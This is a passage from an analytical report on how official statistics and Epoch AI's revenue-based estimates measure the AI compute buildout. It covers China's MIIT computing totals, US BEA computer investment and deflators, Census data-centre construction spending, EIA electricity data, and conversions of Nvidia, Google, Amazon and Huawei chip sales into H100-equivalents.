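The official computing total might include some of these chips, because operators can report capacity without saying where the hardware came from. But an operator with restricted chips may prefer not to report them. The difference between the official total and recorded supply therefore can't be used to estimate undeclared imports either.

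### Whether the figures are usable

One argument for distrusting the official total compares it with the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. 陳, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, relays a South China Morning Post report that the March 2026 total was more than 6,000 times the capacity of the Chinese machines on the list. Some experts suggested that China might have a vast hidden "pool" of computing power.

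Most of that ratio reflects what TOP500 measures and which machines it includes, so the comparison casts more doubt on TOP500 as a measure of Chinese AI compute than on MIIT's total. The list ranks machines by a test in 64-bit arithmetic, and an H100's peak speed is about 15 times higher in 16-bit arithmetic. Adjusting for that leaves a factor of about 400, which is less worrying because the list doesn't try to cover all Chinese data centres. Operators enter it voluntarily, and the computer scientist Jack Dongarra told the newspaper that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines.

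A more serious objection is that outsiders can't audit the total. MIIT announces it without listing the facilities or breaking it down by chip, and local officials may want to report success. Evidence of idle government-built centres also suggests that the incentive to build capacity has been stronger than the incentive to use it.

If every total is too high by the same proportion, say 40 percent, the growth rate calculated from them is still correct. But the growth rate is unreliable if coverage or definitions change, as they did between 2023 and 2025.

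The totals are at least physically plausible, because the reported racks have enough rated power to run the reported computing capacity. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, and Chinese statistics conventionally rate a standard rack at 2.5 kilowatts, which gives about 34 gigawatts in total. The intelligent computing total for the same date converts to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That many H100s would need about 2.3 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Even if the chips in China used three times as much power per operation, they would need only about a fifth of the racks' rated power. This test can't detect a moderate exaggeration.

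The sceptics are right that the statistics are not reliable enough for precise comparisons, such as whether China added more compute in one quarter than in the previous one. The statistics are better evidence of the longer trend, because imperfect coverage is unlikely to explain a total that more than tripled in 15 months. To explain the whole increase, the system would have to have missed at least 70 percent of China's AI computing capacity in June 2025.

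## US investment, construction and electricity data

The US government publishes estimates of business investment in computers, electricity sales and spending on data centre construction, but unlike China it publishes no total for computing capacity. These estimates are the closest official US measures of the compute buildout, though none separates AI hardware from other equipment.

### How BEA estimates investment in computers

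The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the national accounts every quarter, and they include a line for business investment in computers and peripheral equipment. It covers servers, but also office PCs, storage drives and printers. BEA mostly works out this investment from supply instead of asking companies what they bought. It adds up the computers that became available in the country and subtracts those that went to other uses, an approach called the commodity-flow method:

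investment = domestic shipments + imports − exports − purchases by households and governments − additions to inventories

Suppose that in one quarter American plants ship $30 billion of computers and importers bring in $90 billion. Exporters send $15 billion abroad, households and governments buy $20 billion, and inventories grow by $5 billion. The remaining $80 billion is business investment.

BEA does the full calculation only when it revises past years. For recent quarters, it extends the last detailed estimate using indicators that are available sooner, mainly customs data and measures of domestic production. The production measures include the Federal Reserve's index of computer output, which is prone to large revisions. Imports matter more than domestic production because foreign plants assemble most servers. The investment series is largely based on customs data, so agreement between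 the two is weak evidence that either is right. The main advantage of the investment series over company accounts is that it includes purchases by private companies that don't publish accounts.

BEA may miss some of the servers that manufacturers build for cloud companies. Suppose a cloud company imports $40,000 of accelerator boards and pays a contract manufacturer in Texas $10,000 to build them into a server. If the manufacturer had bought the boards itself, it would have reported a $50,000 shipment, and measured investment would have risen by that amount. Instead, it may report only its $10,000 fee. Because the boards entered the country under a customs code for parts, BEA may assume that a factory used them up in making something else and leave $40,000 of investment out of the accounts. The economists David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel argued in 2018 that official figures missed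 much of the equipment that cloud companies were building for themselves. The problem could grow as server assembly moves to Texas, since a finished server imported from Mexico or Taiwan is much easier to recognise as a capital good.

### The 2026 figures and their deflator

Nominal investment in computers reached an annual rate of $325.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from $186.1 billion a year earlier, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. An annual rate is four times the quarter's seasonally adjusted spending, so companies invested about $81 billion in those three months.

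The table compares the nominal series with FRED's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* and the deflator from FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. Growth is measured from a year earlier.

| Period | Nominal level | Nominal growth | Change in deflator | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $178.7 billion | 19.9% | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| 2025 | $270.8 billion | 51.5% | 1.6% | 49.1% |
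| First quarter of 2026 | About $386 billion (annual rate) | 73.3% | 5.0% | 65.4% |

The first-quarter nominal growth rate comes from FRED's April 30, 2026 vintage, and the real rate and deflator come from the May 28 vintage. The real rate and deflator together imply nominal growth of about 73.6 percent, so BEA barely revised the series between the two dates. Both vintages predate BEA's September 2026 annual update.

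The deflator accounts for the 8-point gap between nominal and real growth in early 2026. Most of its increase was recent. It rose 3.3 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and higher memory prices are a plausible cause.

The deflator's long-run level is harder to believe for AI hardware. With 2017 as 100, FRED shows it at 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that computers of constant quality cost 8 percent more than in 2017. An H100 can perform about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator in 2017, so a given amount of AI computing has become cheaper unless an H100 server costs more than eight times as much per accelerator as a V100 server did. If quality-adjusted prices had fallen by 20 percent over the year to early 2026 instead of rising by 5 percent, real investment would have grown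 by 117 percent. Nominal investment deflated by a forecaster's own estimate of the price of an H100-equivalent is probably a better guide to computing capacity than BEA's real series.

Growth continued in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in information processing equipment, a broader group that includes computers, rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent after inflation, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Tribune's *US GDP growth accelerates to 3.4 pc in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that computers contributed more than any other type of equipment. The annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Growth within the quarter was about 8.3 percent (1.083⁴ ≈ 1.374).

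BEA then raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to business investment in AI and software. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised nominal GDP growth by only 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so lower estimated inflation accounts for about a third of the 0.9-point increase in real growth. BEA left its estimate of consumer price inflation unchanged, so the lower price estimates were almost certainly for goods and services that businesses or governments bought. These may have included computers, but the headline figures don't identify the products.

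### Why imported servers raise investment but not GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

When a cloud company buys a $50,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $50,000, so GDP doesn't change. If the company also pays American electricians $2,000 to install the server, GDP rises by $2,000. The GDP formula subtracts imports only because its spending totals include foreign goods, and GDP is meant to measure American production.

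Imports of AI equipment leave US GDP about the same, because they are subtracted as imports but also counted as investment. Looking only at the subtraction can make AI appear to shrink the economy. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, relays an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. Horwich reports Waugh's estimate that the US trade deficit in 2025 would have been 16 percent smaller without AI's effects on trade. That smaller deficit would have meant fewer servers in American data centres rather than more American output.

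The two entries don't always fall in the same quarter. A server that arrives in September and waits in a warehouse until November adds to imports and inventories in the third quarter. In the fourth quarter, it leaves inventories and becomes business investment in equipment. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists inventories, especially those of wholesalers and manufacturers, among the main reasons that investment rose. Some of that stock may have been AI hardware on its way to data centres.

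If BEA records an import but misses the investment or inventory it became, as with the omitted $40,000 of boards in the Texas example, measured GDP is too low until a revision corrects it. Overstating imports has the same effect. In June 2026, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised estimated first-quarter growth by 0.5 percentage points, mainly because BEA had revised imports down.

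GDP growth is therefore almost useless for tracking the compute buildout. In the fourth quarter of 2025, real investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 80.0 percent, according to FRED, while BEA's estimate of GDP growth, published the following April, was 0.5 percent. AI-related spending as a share of investment is more informative. Information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947, according to a study by Kalyani and Li described on The FRED Blog.

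### What the construction figures cover

Construction spending on American data centres reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 93.9 percent more than a year earlier (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). That is about $8.8 billion for the month. The Census Bureau published the figure on December 1, a month after October ended, so it is much timelier than the investment data.

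The bureau's survey estimates the value of construction work completed each month, according to NCCER's *Private Construction Spending Patterns Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The bureau samples private projects, with large ones more likely to be included, and asks their owners how much work contractors have done. The value of a $1 billion building therefore enters the data as work proceeds, not all at once when construction starts or ends.

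These statistics divide private offices into general offices, financial offices and data centres. Data centres now make up more than two-thirds of the category, compared with 11 percent before the pandemic, so the total for "offices" has become mostly a measure of data centres. It is not evidence that companies want more space for staff, because spending on ordinary offices fell by 1 percent in October.

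BDCnetwork's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) notes that the figures exclude racks and servers. They should include wiring, plumbing and cooling equipment that contractors build into the structure. Cooling parts that arrive inside a server rack count as equipment, so a change in cooling design can move spending between the construction and equipment series. A separate power plant for a data centre would probably be counted under "power", where private construction rose 12.1 percent in the year to September.

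Sampling error is fairly small. The Census Bureau's monthly release gives no separate margin of error for data centres, but the standard errors for private offices as a whole in *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) imply a 90 percent interval of about 0.7 percentage points on either side of that month's 5.5 percent increase. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October* (2026) reports that data-centre spending has risen by at least 8 percent in each of the five months to October, which sampling error could hardly produce.

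Revisions are a bigger concern, especially for data centres. The Census Bureau has raised its estimate of data-centre construction spending for April 2026 by at least 9 percent. The original estimate was $50.7 billion, according to Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reports that October's rate was $49.7 billion higher than at the start of the year, which implies a starting level of $55.5 billion. Spending rose every month in between, so the current figure for April must be above $55.5 billion. Revisions to total construction spending are usually modest. The first estimate for September 2026 was $2,186 billion, and a month later it was $2,180 billion, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Construction Spending Jumps More Than Expected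 In October* (2026).

Revisions also changed the much-quoted date when data-centre spending first overtook office spending. BDCnetwork reported in March 2026 that this had happened in December 2025, but in the data that Peck used nine months later, it had happened in April 2025. The latest figures are the ones to use for dating when the building boom accelerated, but testing whether the series could have given an early warning requires the original figures.

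All of these amounts are nominal. Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) presents a series in constant 2021 dollars, following an approach BEA adopted for data centres in 2025. If construction costs rose by 5 percent over the year to October, the 93.9 percent increase in spending would correspond to about 85 percent more building work. Price changes therefore matter less here than for memory chips.

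### From building costs to chips

A building costs far less than the equipment inside it. Axios (2026) cites estimates that construction is roughly 20 percent of a data centre's total cost. On that basis, a $1 billion building will eventually hold $4 billion of equipment. If the owner spends $50,000 on equipment for every accelerator, including its share of the server and network, the building holds 80,000 accelerators. The result depends heavily on the construction share:

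| Construction share of total cost | Equipment per $1 billion of construction | Accelerators at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $5.7 billion | 113,000 |
| 20% | $4.0 billion | 80,000 |
| 30% | $2.3 billion | 47,000 |

The investment data are roughly consistent with a construction share of 20 percent. In the first quarter of 2026, companies were investing in computers at an annual rate about $237 billion above the 2023 total. Data-centre construction was running at about $55 billion a year at the start of 2026, and at about $47 billion in July 2025, according to the growth rate that Axios reports. The increase in computer investment was four to five times construction spending. This is only a rough check, since companies were already buying many servers for data centres in 2023 and some of the later increase went to other computers.

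The table also doesn't show when the chips arrive. Suppose builders spend $50 million a month for 20 months on the $1 billion building, and the owner then installs $4 billion of equipment over five months. Halfway through construction, the Census Bureau has recorded $500 million of construction spending and BEA has recorded no equipment investment. When construction ends, equipment investment jumps to $800 million a month. In real projects the two phases overlap more, because owners often open a large site one hall at a time.

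When construction grows quickly, this delay distorts comparisons between the two series. With a one-year lag, equipment spending in October 2026 would be four times the $54 billion annual rate of construction in October 2025, or $217 billion. That is only about twice the construction rate in October 2026, so someone who compared the two figures for the same month could wrongly conclude that construction makes up a third of the cost of a data centre.

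The 20 percent share suggests that a year of construction at October's rate would make room for about $420 billion of equipment, or 8.4 million accelerators, most of which would go into service in 2027 and 2028. This is close to an upper limit for these buildings, because some will hold ordinary servers and others may wait for power or chips. The estimate excludes replacement accelerators in existing buildings, which an owner can refit several times with little new construction.

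The four largest American cloud companies spent $208.7 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad News (2026). Three months of construction at September's annual rate of $97.4 billion would equal about 12 percent of that. The comparison is loose because the companies also build abroad, and other firms build many of the data centres they rent.

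### What electricity data add

An accelerator in a warehouse, or a server in a finished building that is not yet connected to the grid, counts as an import and may count as investment, but it draws no power. Electricity use is therefore the only one of these measures that depends on whether the hardware is running.

Official US electricity data are too coarse to be a good measure of the compute buildout. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, publishes monthly electricity sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers. Data centres mostly belong to the commercial group, along with shops, schools and hospitals. EIA's long-term outlook for 2026 separates out the electricity used by servers and their cooling within that group, but these figures are modelled rather than metered (OK Energy Today, *Data center electricity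 use on the rise*, 2026).

A data-centre campus that draws a steady gigawatt uses about 0.73 terawatt-hours (TWh) a month. American commercial customers buy roughly 120 TWh a month, so the campus would raise the total by about 0.6 percent. A hot summer month can easily raise it by more. State sales figures are more useful, because one large campus can visibly change a state's total. They would still exclude electricity that a campus generates with its own gas turbines, because it isn't sold.

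EIA has started to fill this gap with three voluntary pilot studies, launched in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA (2026) describes the plan). It asked each company about at least one site, including its energy sources, electricity consumption and servers. According to Kearney, the initial questions also covered backup power.

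The pilots can test whether companies understand the questions and have the data, but they can't produce a national total, because companies could refuse to take part and those with many sites could choose which one to report. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a reply in which EIA promised a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were to finish by September 30, 2026. EIA doesn't appear to have published results by early December. It has moved slowly because of a previous attempt, a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners that it halted in 2024 after two companies sued.

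Forecasters meanwhile rely on models. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. In outline, it estimates the number of servers in use from shipments and assumed lifetimes, multiplies that by their average power draw, and adds cooling and other overhead, rather than totalling electricity bills. If the model assumed that servers drew 50 percent of their maximum power on average instead of 60 percent, the total would be a sixth lower for the same number of servers.

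This makes the IEA's figures a poor independent check on chip counts. If a forecaster divides the growth in electricity use by the power of an accelerator, the result partly reproduces the shipment data that went into the model. Definitions of a data centre also vary. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) notes that a widely used American estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory includes telecoms sites and companies' own server rooms as well as the largest cloud facilities. Growth in AI is harder to see in such a broad total.

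### How many accelerators one megawatt can run

Estimating the number of accelerators from power data requires assumptions about a server's maximum power per accelerator, the average share of that maximum it draws, and the overhead for cooling and electrical losses.

accelerators per megawatt = 1,000 kilowatts ÷ (maximum server power per accelerator × average load × overhead)

Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs draws roughly 135 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. An overhead of 1.2 means the whole site uses 20 percent more power than its computing equipment. Results in the table are rounded to the nearest ten.

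| Overhead | H100, full load | H100, 70% load | GB300, full load | GB300, 70% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 700 | 1,000 | 480 | 680 |
| 1.2 | 640 | 920 | 440 | 630 |
| 1.4 | 550 | 780 | 380 | 540 |

The full-load columns suit announcements of a site's capacity, because the operator has to be able to supply every server at its peak. The 70 percent columns suit metered electricity, which reflects average use. If a site draws an average of one megawatt and its H100 servers run at 70 percent load, using their full-load power would undercount the accelerators by 30 percent.

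The chip model matters at least as much as the overhead. Knowing that a site uses GB300s at 70 percent load narrows the range to between 540 and 680 chips per megawatt. A megawatt runs fewer GB300s than H100s, but each GB300 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. At full load and an overhead of 1.2, a megawatt therefore provides about 640 H100-equivalents with H100s and 1,100 with GB300s. An operator that replaces H100s with GB300s can increase computing capacity by more than 70 percent without using more power.

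The same conversion gives an upper estimate of the number of accelerators behind the growth in the IEA's totals. The rise of 70 TWh between 2024 and 2025 equals an extra 8 gigawatts of average demand. If all of it came from AI, at 70 percent load and an overhead of 1.2, that would mean between 5 and 7 million additional accelerators. The true number was probably lower because other servers also contributed to the growth. The calculation compares yearly averages, so it misses much of the effect of accelerators that started running late in 2025.

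### How the 2025 shutdown delayed the data

The federal government shutdown of October and November 2025 disrupted the US series for months after it ended. BEA replaced its first two estimates of third-quarter GDP with a single estimate, published on December 23 (BEA 2025). The table gives the planned and actual release dates for that quarter and the next.

| BEA estimate | Planned date | Actual date | Delay |
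|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, advance | October 30 | December 23 | 54 days |
| Third quarter, second | November 26 | December 23 | 27 days |
| Third quarter, third | December 19 | January 22 | 34 days |
| Fourth quarter, advance | January 29 | February 20 | 22 days |
| Fourth quarter, second | February 26 | March 13 | 15 days |
| Fourth quarter, third | March 27 | April 9 | 13 days |

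Construction data were also late. When The Real Deal published *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026) on February 2, the latest figure for data centres was for October, although November's would normally have been out by then. The Census Bureau released both the November and December figures on February 27, in *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026).

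The shutdown also left prices uncollected in October, so BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) used estimates in their place. The deflator for computers hardly changed in the fourth quarter, then rose 3.3 percent in the next. If computers were among the products with missing prices, some of that increase may have happened in the fourth quarter, in which case the 80.0 percent real growth rate for that quarter would be too high.

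The third quarter of 2025 is a poor test of how well BEA's first estimates predict later ones. Its initial estimate came out almost two months late and used data that BEA would not normally have had in time. It was therefore probably more accurate than a usual advance estimate, and including it in the average would make BEA's early figures look slightly more reliable than they are.

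## Estimates of AI chips built from company accounts

No official series counts accelerators, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset uses sellers' revenue to estimate how many were sold. It puts sales by the designers it covers at more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million since 2022. The evidence is much better for some companies than for others. Nvidia has to report its revenue and tells investors a good deal about what it sells, while Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys.

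### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Every quarter, Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue from "compute" separately from networking. Epoch AI assumes that hardware brings in 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue, and software and cloud services the rest. It splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price:

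number of chips = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share ÷ average price

The quarter from January 27 to April 27, 2025 is a good example because the evidence on it is unusually detailed. Sales of the H20, the chip for China, were $4.6 billion, or about 13 percent of compute revenue, so compute revenue was about $35 billion. Subtracting 3 percent for software and cloud services leaves $34 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue. The rest must have come from the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. The prices below are the midpoints (geometric means) of Epoch AI's ranges.

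| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | $23.8 billion | $37,200 | 640,000 | 1,620,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,600 | 219,000 | 219,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $34.0 billion | – | 1,263,000 | 1,899,000 |

Almost a third of the chips were H20s, but they provided only 3 percent of the computing capacity.

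Epoch AI then converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter. The first 26 days of 2025 fall in Nvidia's previous fiscal quarter, for which $11 billion of Blackwell revenue implies about 296,000 chips. The first calendar quarter therefore includes 26/91 of those chips and 64/91 of the following fiscal quarter's 640,000, or about 535,000. This rough calculation is within 3 percent of the median of 521,000 in Epoch AI's January 2026 data.

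Price errors don't carry through symmetrically, because price is the number one divides by.

| True prices compared with the assumption | H100-equivalents in the quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 20% higher | 1.58 million | −17% |
| All 20% lower | 2.37 million | +25% |
| Only the B200 20% higher | 1.63 million | −14% |
| Only the B200 20% lower | 2.30 million | +21% |
| Only the H20 20% lower | 1.91 million | +1% |

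Errors in splitting the revenue between chip types can matter less. If 5 percent of the hardware revenue came from Hopper chips instead of Blackwell, the total would fall by less than 3 percent.

Epoch AI turns these uncertainties into a range with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values for the uncertain inputs, recalculates the number of chips each time, and reports the median and the middle 90 percent of the results. For B200s in the first quarter of 2025, that interval runs from 444,000 to 609,000. Its accuracy depends on the price ranges used as inputs. Analysts estimate the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, part of which Nvidia counts as networking revenue. Epoch AI chose its range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU partly by judgement.

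### How the model compares with Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted each of the two processor dies in a Blackwell separately, so the second figure is 3 million GPUs by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is within 3 percent of Nvidia's only because the overestimate of Hoppers partly offsets the underestimate of Blackwells. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is about 7 percent too low, because each Blackwell counts for more than a Hopper.

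The Hopper figure is not an independent test of Epoch AI's model. Epoch's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 staff fixed a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so staff slightly raised their price assumptions to compensate.

Blackwell is a better test of the model, and the estimates for it are less accurate. The tops of the 90 percent intervals for every Blackwell entry in the January data add up to 2.97 million, short of 3 million. Independent errors in different quarters would be very unlikely to push every quarter to the top of its interval at once, so either the intervals are too narrow or one mistake affects all the quarters. An average price 15 percent lower than assumed would close the gap. Epoch AI also suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or that cheaper Blackwell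 models sold better than it assumed.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

For a collection of chips of different models, the formula is:

H100-equivalents = Σ (*nᵢ* × *Pᵢ* ÷ *P*ₕ₁₀₀)

Here *nᵢ* is the number of chips of model *i*, *Pᵢ* is that model's peak number of 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, and *P*ₕ₁₀₀ is the same figure for the H100. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it believes AI companies now use it widely to train and run AI models.

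The table uses the conversion rates and approximate prices in Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $15,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
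| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | $20,000 | $26,000 |

A billion dollars buys B200s equivalent to about 68,000 H100s, or TPU v7s equivalent to about 200,000. This comparison overstates the TPU's price advantage, because the TPU price is what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, and excludes Google's own design costs.

The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100. Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software all affect how much work a chip can do. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For running models, the unit may understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

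### Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers

For Google, Epoch AI has to estimate both the revenue and the price. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65 percent of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for around 90 percent of those, which gives about $12 billion. To get a price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor die, HBM, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

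price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60 percent margin. Outside estimates of its price range from $8,000 to $13,000. Estimates of the split between TPU versions rely heavily on conversations with experts, and the split can affect the results more than the price does. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates, mainly by assuming faster switches to newer chips. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent.

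The largest known error concerns Amazon. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the total number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. This estimate relied on a judgement that two large data centres, studied using satellite data and Amazon's statements, held about half of the chips. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI adopted in March. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the world total, but the error would have badly misled anyone forecasting Amazon's capacity.

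Epoch AI bases its Huawei estimate on other analysts' figures. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend accelerators and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. Epoch AI uses the SemiAnalysis estimate, which is much more detailed, and converts it into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. If the Commerce Department's figure covered all of Huawei's output, the true number would be far below that interval, but Epoch AI suggests the figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

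Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, publishes the best unit data. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,204 small chips for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators. These add only about 29,000 H100-equivalents, so Cambricon's precise data hardly improves the estimate of the world total.

### Growth since 2022

Epoch AI's first release of AI chip sales data put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds that these chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting power for the rest of the server and the building.

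Epoch AI also calculated that available computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. However, it fitted this trend to the computing capacity sold each quarter, so the rate describes growth in what buyers add each quarter and does not directly measure growth in their accumulated stock.

The latest estimate, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, is lower. It found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no recorded revenue by July. A two-year forecast would multiply quarterly sales by about 11 if growth were 3.3-fold a year, but by about 6 if it were 2.5-fold. Epoch AI also estimates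 that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs for Google in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 2 million H100s. Broadcom shipped 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, and their total computing capacity doubled.

The table sets Epoch AI's figures beside the Federal Reserve's index for semiconductors and other electronic components, as FRED showed it in June 2026.

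| Year | H100-equivalents sold | Total since 2022, at year-end | Federal Reserve index (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | 0.28 million | 130.7 |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | 135.4 |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 144.4 |
| 2025 | About 13 million | About 20 million | 165.0 |

The values for the first three years are sums of the medians in the January 2026 data, which still contain the old Amazon figures. The last row is Epoch AI's later total of about 20 million minus those three sums. The early years leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei, and most of Google's chips in 2022, so the table somewhat overstates growth. This barely affects the comparison with the Federal Reserve's index, which rose only 26 percent over the three years.

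### Why the Federal Reserve's index rose by only 26 percent

Nvidia's figures allow a cleaner comparison because they cover both ends of the period. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, the H100-equivalents it sold rose 32-fold. Unit sales rose 4.7-fold, and average performance per chip rose 6.9-fold as B200s and B300s replaced A100s. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 56 percent of the growth.

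The Federal Reserve's price-per-transistor method would capture part of that improvement if the chips were made in American plants. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 has 208 billion transistors, 3.8 times as many as an A100, which has 54 billion. The B200's peak 8-bit speed is about 8 times the A100's.

The more important reason is that the index leaves out everything made in Taiwan. Suppose accelerators had made up just 1 percent of the index in 2022, their output then grew 32-fold, and all other output stayed flat. With fixed weights, the index would have risen by 31 percent, more than it actually did. Accelerators must therefore have made up less than 1 percent of the index in 2022, unless output of accelerators made in the United States grew far more slowly than Nvidia's total.

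Product mix also keeps the index steady, because most of what the industry group makes had no comparable boom.

The table's second column and the index both measure flows, so the difference between a stock and a flow explains none of the gap between them. It does affect the comparison with the third column, which measures a stock. The stock of AI computing capacity nearly tripled in 2025, while sales grew about 2.5-fold, so comparing the stock's growth with an index of production would exaggerate the gap.

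### Who owns the chips

A companion dataset breaks down the same chips by owner. The five largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and then checks the results against each company's capital spending. This check led Epoch AI to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11 percent to about 13 percent, because at 11 percent Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending in 2025, which seemed implausible during an AI boom. The dataset assigns all of Google's and Amazon's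 own chips to Google and Amazon, which is why the five companies' share of computing capacity exceeds their share of Nvidia's revenue. Any error in the sales estimates carries over into these figures, and the split adds further uncertainty.

### Analysts, installation delays and old chips

One objection to this approach is that it depends on what companies choose to disclose and what analysts believe. Companies must report their revenue and have it audited, but these requirements don't cover chip prices or the split between chip models. SemiAnalysis supplies evidence on Nvidia's prices, Amazon's costs and Huawei's volumes, so a consistent error in its figures could affect several estimates at once. Random sampling within the assumed ranges wouldn't reveal such an error. Epoch AI's best reply is that the evidence is firmest for Nvidia, which supplies over 60 percent of the total.

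The dataset also counts chips before anyone has switched them on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between an Nvidia sale and a working chip. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *L* years, then:

installed stock = delivered stock × *g*^(−*L*)

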